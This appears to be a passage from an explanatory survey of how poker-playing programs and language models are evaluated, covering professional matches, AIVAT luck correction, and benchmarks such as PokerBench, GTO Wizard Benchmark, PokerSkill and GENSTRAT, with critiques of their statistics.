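Researchers have used long matches against professionals to show that their programs play at an expert level or better. The results below are the programs' winnings in mbb/hand, with 95% margins. The margins for Libratus and Pluribus are calculated from the published p-value and standard errors.

| | DeepStack | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
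| Players per hand | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Professionals | 33 | 4 | 13, five at a time |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| Result in chips | 492 ± 220 | 147 ± about 80 | −70 ± 172 |
| Result with AIVAT | 486 ± 40 | – | 48 ± 49 |

DeepStack's opponents came from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker. The organisers asked each of them to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the best three results. To rank the players, they used AIVAT instead of chips. The difference was large for some of them:

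| Professional | DeepStack's result in chips | DeepStack's result with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |

Sturc won chips from DeepStack, probably through luck. Of the 11 players who finished 3,000 hands, he was the only one DeepStack did not beat by a statistically significant margin.

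There is little doubt that DeepStack was better than this group, but the group may not represent the best human play. Brown and Sandholm (2017) object that these professionals did not specialise in heads-up no-limit and that DeepStack had never been shown to beat the leading earlier programs. The incentives were also weak, since a player with no hope of finishing in the top three had nothing more to win. DeepStack won an average of 394 mbb/hand against the 11 players who finished. The overall result implies that it won about 740 mbb/hand against the 22 who stopped early, almost what they would have lost by folding every hand.

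Libratus played four leading heads-up specialists over 20 days. The professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool, with $20,000 guaranteed to each. The organisers divided the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each player did than the worst of the four, so they all had a reason to keep trying even when the team was far behind. The match also used duplicate deals, in which two of the professionals received the cards that Libratus held against the other two.

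Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, assuming that the hands were independent and all had the same distribution of results. That wasn't strictly true, because Libratus added responses to new bet sizes overnight, so the program changed during the match. Still, Libratus beat each professional individually, and the margin was large enough that this assumption is unlikely to have changed the conclusion. The p-value accounts for luck over many hands but not for using only four people to represent top human players.

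Pluribus's result depends much more on AIVAT. The program lost chips over its 10,000 hands, but the corrected estimate was a win of 48 mbb/hand with a standard error of 25, according to Kim and Sandholm. The researchers used a one-sided test of whether the program was winning, and the result was significant at the 5% level. A two-sided 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97, so the evidence is weaker than for the two heads-up programs.

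Outsiders can't reproduce the correction from the public hands because Pluribus's action probabilities aren't available. When Kim and Sandholm applied an older method that corrects only for the cards, they got −98 with a standard error of 85. That result is consistent with the published win, but the conclusion relies on information that only the program's designers have. In a six-player game, the result also depends on how the other players act toward one another, so the same program might win more or less at a different table.

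### What a match cannot show

A win over one opponent doesn't establish a ranking. Paper beats rock but loses to scissors, and in the limit hold'em experiments described earlier, best responses that beat one program lost to others.

A change can also improve a program's match results while making it easier to exploit. An early version of Libratus, which didn't search during play, lost to the program Baby Tartanian8 by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand. After Brown and Sandholm removed actions that Libratus rarely chose late in a hand, it won by 18 ± 21 mbb/hand. They say this kind of change tends to help against opponents that don't adapt, but makes a strategy more predictable and therefore easier to exploit.

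*GTO Wizard Benchmark* distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never uses and that loses chips on average against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is using an equilibrium action too often or too rarely.

Rock-paper-scissors has no value mistakes, because every choice breaks even on average against equilibrium play. A match against an equilibrium opponent therefore can't distinguish a perfect player from one who always chooses rock.

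Poker has both value mistakes and frequency mistakes. In Kuhn poker, calling a bet with the jack is a value mistake. Player one makes a frequency mistake by always calling with the queen instead of calling a third of the time. This doesn't increase player one's average loss against an equilibrium opponent, but if player two notices and stops bluffing with the jack, that loss triples.

AIVAT doesn't help here because it only gives a more precise estimate of the average result against a particular opponent. Against the equilibrium opponent, that average is the same whether player one calls with every queen or with a third of them. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents either, so a match against it measures only value mistakes. A clear loss shows that a player makes such mistakes, but a tie would not show that the player is hard to exploit.

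Human professionals can exploit a program that takes an action too often or too rarely, if they have time to notice the pattern. DeepStack's opponents played at most 3,000 hands each, which gave them little chance to find such patterns. The four specialists who played Libratus had 20 days to study it, but the program also filled gaps in its strategy overnight, selecting them based on the bet sizes the specialists favoured.

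## How language models are tested at poker

A match against a solver measures a language model's value mistakes the same way it measures any other player's. But these matches are slow, because a model that reasons at length can take several minutes to play one hand. Some researchers therefore quiz models instead, and others grade the explanations that models write. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

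### Agreement with a solver

*PokerBench* tests language models on 11,000 situations from six-player no-limit hold'em, 1,000 of them before the flop. The model receives the cards and the betting so far and outputs an action, which counts as correct if it matches a poker solver's. A stricter score also requires the right bet size.

With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 chose the solver's action 65.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% for Llama-3-70B and 39.7% for ChatGPT 3.5. GPT-4's score fell to 53.6% when the bet size also had to match. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 80.6% after the researchers fine-tuned it on 110,000 other solver decisions.

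A player can agree with a solver more often and still lose more chips, because some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose a player in Kuhn poker faces a bet. Folding the king costs three chips, since calling wins two and folding loses one. Calling with the jack costs only one chip. Both count as one wrong answer on a quiz that scores agreement with the solver.

Mixed strategies cause a different problem. *PokerBench* includes only situations where the solver chooses one action more than half the time, and it counts only that action as correct. In the Kuhn equilibrium used earlier, player one folds the queen to a bet two thirds of the time. Only folding would count as correct here, so a player who followed this equilibrium would score 67% on this question, while a player who always folded would score 100% despite being easier to exploit.

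The score also gives rare decisions more weight than they have in a real game. Folding is correct so often in ordinary play that a player who always folded would score close to 90% on a representative sample of hands. To keep that strategy from scoring well, the test uses situations in which folding, calling and checking are each correct a quarter of the time, and betting or raising is correct in the rest.

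A higher score can still predict better play. The researchers saved three versions of the fine-tuned Llama model during training and had them play 50,000 heads-up hands per pairing, with stacks of 100 big blinds:

| Winner's agreement with the solver | Loser's agreement | Winner's result (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | 69.6% | 24.8 |
| 69.6% | 61.3% | 35.0 |
| 80.6% | 61.3% | 50.9 |

If the standard deviation is about 13 big blinds per hand, as in the match at the same stack depth described earlier, the margin of error is about 11 bb/100, so all three wins are clear. But these are versions of one model at different stages of training, which is the easiest case for such a prediction.

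The final version then lost to GPT-4 by 22 bb/100, despite its much higher quiz score. The match lasted only 1,000 hands, and its margin of error, about ±81 bb/100, is too wide to show which model is better. The hand records do show that the fine-tuned model was weak against the "donk bet", a bet into the player who did the betting on the previous round. GPT-4 made this bet often and won every hand in which it did. Solvers rarely make it, so the fine-tuned model had seldom seen it in training. The quiz couldn't have revealed this weakness, because its situations also assume that both players follow the solver.

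### Chips lost to a solver

*GTO Wizard Benchmark*, published in March 2026, tested each model over 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, with stacks of 200 big blinds. The models had no equity calculator or other tools. For each decision, they received a text description of the hand so far and returned an action with a one- or two-sentence explanation. AIVAT corrected the results for luck.

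The table shows some of the results with 95% margins, calculated from the standard errors in the paper's appendix:

| Player | Result (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 7.3 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 ± 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.4 |
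| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 ± 13.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Always folding | −64.6 ± 3.4 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Random play | −284.9 ± 29.6 |

GPT-4 lost about twice as much as a player who folds every hand, while GPT-5.3 lost about a quarter as much. Always folding loses less than the usual 75 bb/100 here, partly because the solver sometimes folds its small blind first. The improvement over less than three years is far too large to be due to luck.

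However, the order of the top five could easily be luck. GPT-5.3 is clearly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is 6 bb/100, with a margin of error of about 12. The paper's main results table makes the leaders' scores look more precise than they are, because it gives one standard error for the GPT-5 models and 95% margins for most of the others.

In actual chips, GPT-5.4 finished 29 bb/100 ahead of the solver and Claude Opus 4.6 finished 21 bb/100 ahead, but both had been lucky. After AIVAT corrected for luck, both were losing players.

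Reasoning made a large difference. GPT-5.4 lost about 40 bb/100 less with extra high reasoning than with none. Playing the 5,000 hands with extra high reasoning cost $1,915 and took 636 hours, or about 38 cents and nearly eight minutes per hand.

The paper says that models are progressing toward the level of human professionals, but it reports no human results against GTO Wizard AI. Good professionals usually win about 5 bb/100 against other people, which can't be compared with a model's loss rate against the solver.

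### Misread cards and predictable play

Some of the mistakes come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as suited or the reverse, and every other model made similar errors. Earlier models made worse errors. GPT-4 mistook a board of 2-6-5-5-5 for five fives and concluded that the hand would probably end in a tie.

*PokerSkill* quotes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 held 4♥7♠ on a board of 5♥4♣3♥4♠3♠ but described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair. *PokerSkill* says that the model held three fours, but the hand is a full house.

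Misreading suits probably explains little of GPT-5.3's loss. The model loses 16 big blinds per hundred hands and misreads about two of those hands. To account for the whole loss, each misreading would have to cost eight big blinds on average. A player who imagines a flush can lose that much, but most of these errors only make a starting hand look slightly better or worse than it is.

The models also play too predictably. In the big blind, GPT-5.3 reraises only with its very best hands and calls with nearly everything else, so an observant opponent would know to fold against a reraise. GTO Wizard AI mixes its actions much more. The paper concludes that language models evaluate one hand at a time and don't seem to account for ranges.

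The benchmark is a poor test of that conclusion. Its prompt gives the model one aim, to maximise expected value against a solver that approximates equilibrium. Mixing gains nothing against such an opponent, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have no reason to mix. The charts show that the models' strategies would be easy to exploit, but not that the models cannot balance their play. To test that, researchers could tell a model that its opponent will study its past hands, then check whether its frequencies change.

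### Who supplies the opponent

GTO Wizard, the company that produced the benchmark, also sells poker training tools built around the same solver. Its paper describes the solver's exploitability as close to zero but gives no figure. The main evidence for the solver's strength is its win over Slumbot, which doesn't show how close the solver is to equilibrium.

The finding that the models play badly holds despite this gap. GPT-5.3's estimated loss implies an exploitability of about 160 mbb/hand or more, whatever the solver's own flaws. The solver's exploitability would matter more if a model broke even or won, because the benchmark couldn't show whether the model was close to equilibrium or had found a weakness in this particular program.

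The company lets other researchers play against the solver over the internet, so they can check part of the work. They still have to rely on the company for the luck correction, which uses the solver's private action probabilities.

### Adding expert rules

*PokerSkill*, from May 2026, used this service to test whether written advice helps. Its researchers suggest that models know plenty of poker theory but often apply the wrong principle to the situation in front of them. They therefore put a layer of ordinary code between the game and the model:

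1. The code reads the cards and the betting. It assigns the hand to one of 23 classes, describes the shared cards and identifies one of about 60 betting patterns.
2. It selects the relevant advice from a library written by expert players. Before the flop, this includes a table of how often to take each action with each hand.
3. It lists the reasonable actions, and the model chooses one.

Budgets determine which actions are reasonable. For example, a player who pairs the highest shared card and has the best possible side card starts with an attack budget of 3 and a defence budget of 4 in an ordinary pot. Each bet uses up part of the budget, and larger bets use up more. When the attack budget runs out, the code normally removes betting from the list of reasonable actions. If four of the shared cards are of one suit and the player has none of that suit, the rules lower the hand by 3.5 levels,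 and the recommended action is to check or perhaps call one small bet.

Each version played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. The table gives results in mbb/hand, with 95% margins calculated from the reported standard errors:

| Who chooses the action | Ordinary prompt | With the expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 49 | −57 ± 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | −80 ± 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 55 | −87 ± 125 |
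| No model (first action on the list) | – | −132 ± 37 |

The rules cut GPT-5.5's loss by more than half. The improvement is statistically significant for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not for Claude Opus 4.7, whose result with the rules is very imprecise.

The last row conflicts with the paper's claim that the rules alone are not a strong strategy. A program that always took the first action on the list lost exactly as much as GPT-5.5 did with an ordinary prompt. It also lost less than Slumbot, which had lost to the same solver by 194 mbb/hand. The paper uses that comparison as evidence that its language-model players are strong, so the rules deserve the same credit. (The comparison is indirect in both cases, because none of these players faced Slumbot.)

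Adding GPT-5.5 to the rules reduced losses by 75 ± 56 mbb/hand compared with the rules alone. The equivalent gains for the two Claude models could be due to chance. Taking the first listed action is also a crude way to use the rules. A fairer test of the model's judgement would compare it with a program that chooses among the listed actions more carefully, or at random in sensible proportions.

The code prevents the model from misreading its hand, gives it betting frequencies it may not have known, and removes many bad actions. Any of these could account for the improvement. The experiment doesn't separate them, so it also doesn't confirm that models know the theory but apply it badly. The system is "solver-free" only in that it doesn't run a solver during play, since its experts learned much of what they wrote down by studying solvers.

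### Stated reasons and chosen actions

A model's written explanation gives researchers something to examine that ordinary poker programs don't provide. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, compared such explanations with the models' actions in Leduc and heads-up limit hold'em. They describe three recurring problems:

- Models rely on rules of thumb instead of working through ranges and odds.
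- They get facts wrong. GPT-4o called a king and a ten of different suits weak and preferred to fold, although the hand has about 60% equity.
- They act against their own reasoning, which the paper calls a "knowing-doing gap". Qwen2.5-3B explained that a ten and a three was a weak hand and that folding was best, and then raised.

To measure these problems, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 explanations from each model on a scale from 0 to 2, where higher is better. These are the scores in Leduc:

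| Model | Strategic reasoning | Correct facts | Action matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

Models do sometimes act against their own reasoning, but by these scores this is the smallest of the three problems for every model in both games. The smallest model mostly did what it said it would do, but what it said was usually wrong. With only 20 explanations per model, small differences in the last column mean little. GPT-4.1-mini graded its own explanations, although the researchers report that its grades agreed well with human ones.

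The researchers then tried to improve Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning by fine-tuning it on about 5,000 professional-style explanations and rewarding it for actions that a CFR solver favoured. In Leduc, its score for strategic reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, higher than o4-mini's. Its score for correct facts rose only from 0.86 to 1.06, and it still lost an average of 40.5 chips per 100 games to four conventional programs, while o4-mini lost 2.6. The model still played poorly after learning to explain its actions in a professional style, so a grade for the style of an explanation is poor evidence of skill.

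Their second attempt, ToolPoker, lets the model call a solver. A single request returns the solver's recommended action, equities and ranges, which the model uses in its explanation. Training rewards the model for answering with the solver's action. Over 100 games against each opponent, ToolPoker finished 3 chips behind a CFR+ program in Leduc and 5 behind Deep CFR in limit hold'em. Its explanations got nearly perfect grades.

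These results show that a small model can learn to use a poker solver reliably. They provide little evidence about the model's own ability to deal with hidden cards, because the solver handles them. The model's grades are also near-perfect because it copies its facts from the solver.

The matches in this study were also short. In the Leduc matches described earlier, the standard deviation was between 3.5 and 5.8 chips per hand. At similar stakes, luck would move a 100-game total by about 70 to 110 chips in either direction, or somewhat less when players swap seats, as they did in the matches run by Lin and colleagues. The difference between GPT-4o's loss of 8 chips to CFR+ and Qwen2.5-72B's loss of 25 is therefore too small to distinguish from luck. The overall pattern is more convincing because all eight untrained models lost to CFR+.

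### Contests among models

Researchers and companies also rank models by having them play one another. These contests need even more hands than a match against a solver because, when nobody knows either player's exact action probabilities, AIVAT can correct only for luck in the cards.

The Kaggle contest Game Arena is the largest of these. If its 900,000 hands were divided equally among the 45 pairs formed by its ten models, each pair would play 20,000 hands and each model 180,000. With a standard deviation of 24 big blinds per hand, the margin of error would be about ±33 bb/100 for a single pairing and ±11 bb/100 for a model's overall result. Replaying each deal with the seats swapped should narrow both margins. A contest of this size can separate strong models from weak ones and perhaps group them into tiers, but the results of many individual pairings will remain uncertain.

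*Poker Arena* ran 50 tournaments of 20 hands each among seven players. Every player began each tournament with $1,000, and the blinds rose from $5 and $10 to $50 and $100. By the last five hands, the starting stack was worth ten big blinds, so a few large pots could decide a tournament.

Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in total and finished first 14 times. It averaged $315 ± 198 per tournament, with the margin calculated from the published standard deviations, so it was very probably a winning player against these opponents. Kimi K2 was a losing player, averaging −$251 ± 116. Grok 4 came second in winnings, but its average of $74 ± 126 is consistent with breaking even. The four models between Grok and Kimi were statistically tied.

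The researchers also scored each model on nine skills, including bet sizing, bluffing and "composure", which measures whether a model's style stays stable after unlucky losses. Claude ranked only fifth on the average of the nine, and Grok ranked first. *Poker Arena* concludes that ranking the models by chips does not accurately measure their abilities.

An equally good explanation is that the nine scores don't measure what wins chips. Their average gives every skill equal weight, and first place scored only slightly higher than fifth, 0.61 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. One score partly rewards a model for using the vocabulary of ranges in its explanations, and the Qwen experiment shows that a model can learn this vocabulary without playing well. Seven models and 1,000 hands are too few to determine which ranking is better.

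*Poker Arena* also reports that memory of earlier sessions helps some models and hurts others, but its data are too limited to show this. With memory, GPT-5.4 gained $115 per session, Kimi lost $109 and Claude lost $43. Each figure comes from ten paired sessions, and none is statistically significant.

Smaller tests can produce misleading rankings. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played 100 hands against Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, won an average of 1.5 big blinds per hand, while GPT-5 lost 0.7. With a standard deviation of 24 big blinds per hand, each result has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The testing program also made 79 of Qwen3-4B's 258 decisions, checking or calling when it couldn't find an action in the model's output or the output was too long.

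### Newly generated games

The newest models with hold'em scores above are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which *PokerSkill* tested in April and May 2026. None of these studies covers the later models GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

Hold'em also has a drawback as a test of reasoning, because models have read a great deal about it. A model that raises the right starting hands may be recalling a published chart. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating new two-player betting games. Its program randomly combines decks, betting rounds, auctions, chances to look at hidden cards and rules for scoring hands, then rejects games that run too long or give one seat too large an advantage. From 2,000 acceptable games, the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible.

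In one of these games, the deck has eight cards, from ten to king in two suits, and each player gets three. Between two rounds of betting, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. A hand's score is the sum of its cards' ranks, but a pair of jacks adds three points and every king subtracts three. General knowledge of bluffing may help, but the model can't have memorised a strategy for such a game.

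Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches, each consisting of one deal, and every deal was repeated with the seats swapped. The ratings below are differences in chip margin per game from the average model. (A player who wins three chips has a margin of six, because the opponent loses three.)

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
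| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 joined in September 2026 and faced fewer opponents, so their ratings are less certain. The order of the top four isn't settled, but the broader ranking is more reliable, since ratings from the original games predicted the models' order on ten new games with a rank correlation of 0.96.

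Models differed more in games where the best action depends heavily on what happens later in the deal. In the eight games where this dependence was strongest, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 chips, compared with 3.3 across all 50 games.

The researchers could solve 27 of the games exactly and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five strongest models broke even, with an average result of −0.004 chips per deal and an interval from −0.24 to +0.28. The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with no expected loss in 99.1% of the decisions the researchers could score.

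This is much better than any model's result in hold'em, but the solved games are far smaller. The researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third. A model can also break even against an equilibrium player while choosing moves at the wrong frequencies, and the models usually failed to randomise as equilibrium play does. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could exploit this to gain about 0.06 chips per deal against the strongest models and 0.13 against the weakest. They assume that the model's other moves are at equilibrium, so the estimate doesn't fully measure exploitability.

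The models' written reasoning also weakens the claim that language models don't think about ranges. In one three-card game, the rules reveal which player holds the queen, so that player's opponent must hold a jack or a king. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium, in which the opponent always bets the king and bluffs with the jack nine times in thirteen. Calculating that rate requires considering every hand the bettor might hold.

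GPT-6 Astra knew the equilibrium but didn't win that game. It lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama, which always called with the queen. GPT-5.4 always folded the queen. An opponent could have exploited this, but the other models almost never bluffed, so folding was correct against them. A model's result in a single deal therefore depends partly on what it assumes about an opponent it has never played.

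To test how well models respond to a known opponent, Shadarevian and colleagues had three language models write complete playing programs for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs and could read the program's strategy in advance in only some matches. Reading it improved their chip margins by an average of 0.72 per game.

For five of the games, the researchers calculated the best and worst possible responses to each program and scored the models on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it could read the program (scores above 1 are due to luck) and 0.81 when it couldn't. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way. GPT-5.4 could evidently work out a nearly perfect counter-strategy from a written description. The experiment doesn't show whether it could learn the same strategy by watching an opponent play, because each match lasted a single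 deal and the models kept no memory of earlier ones.
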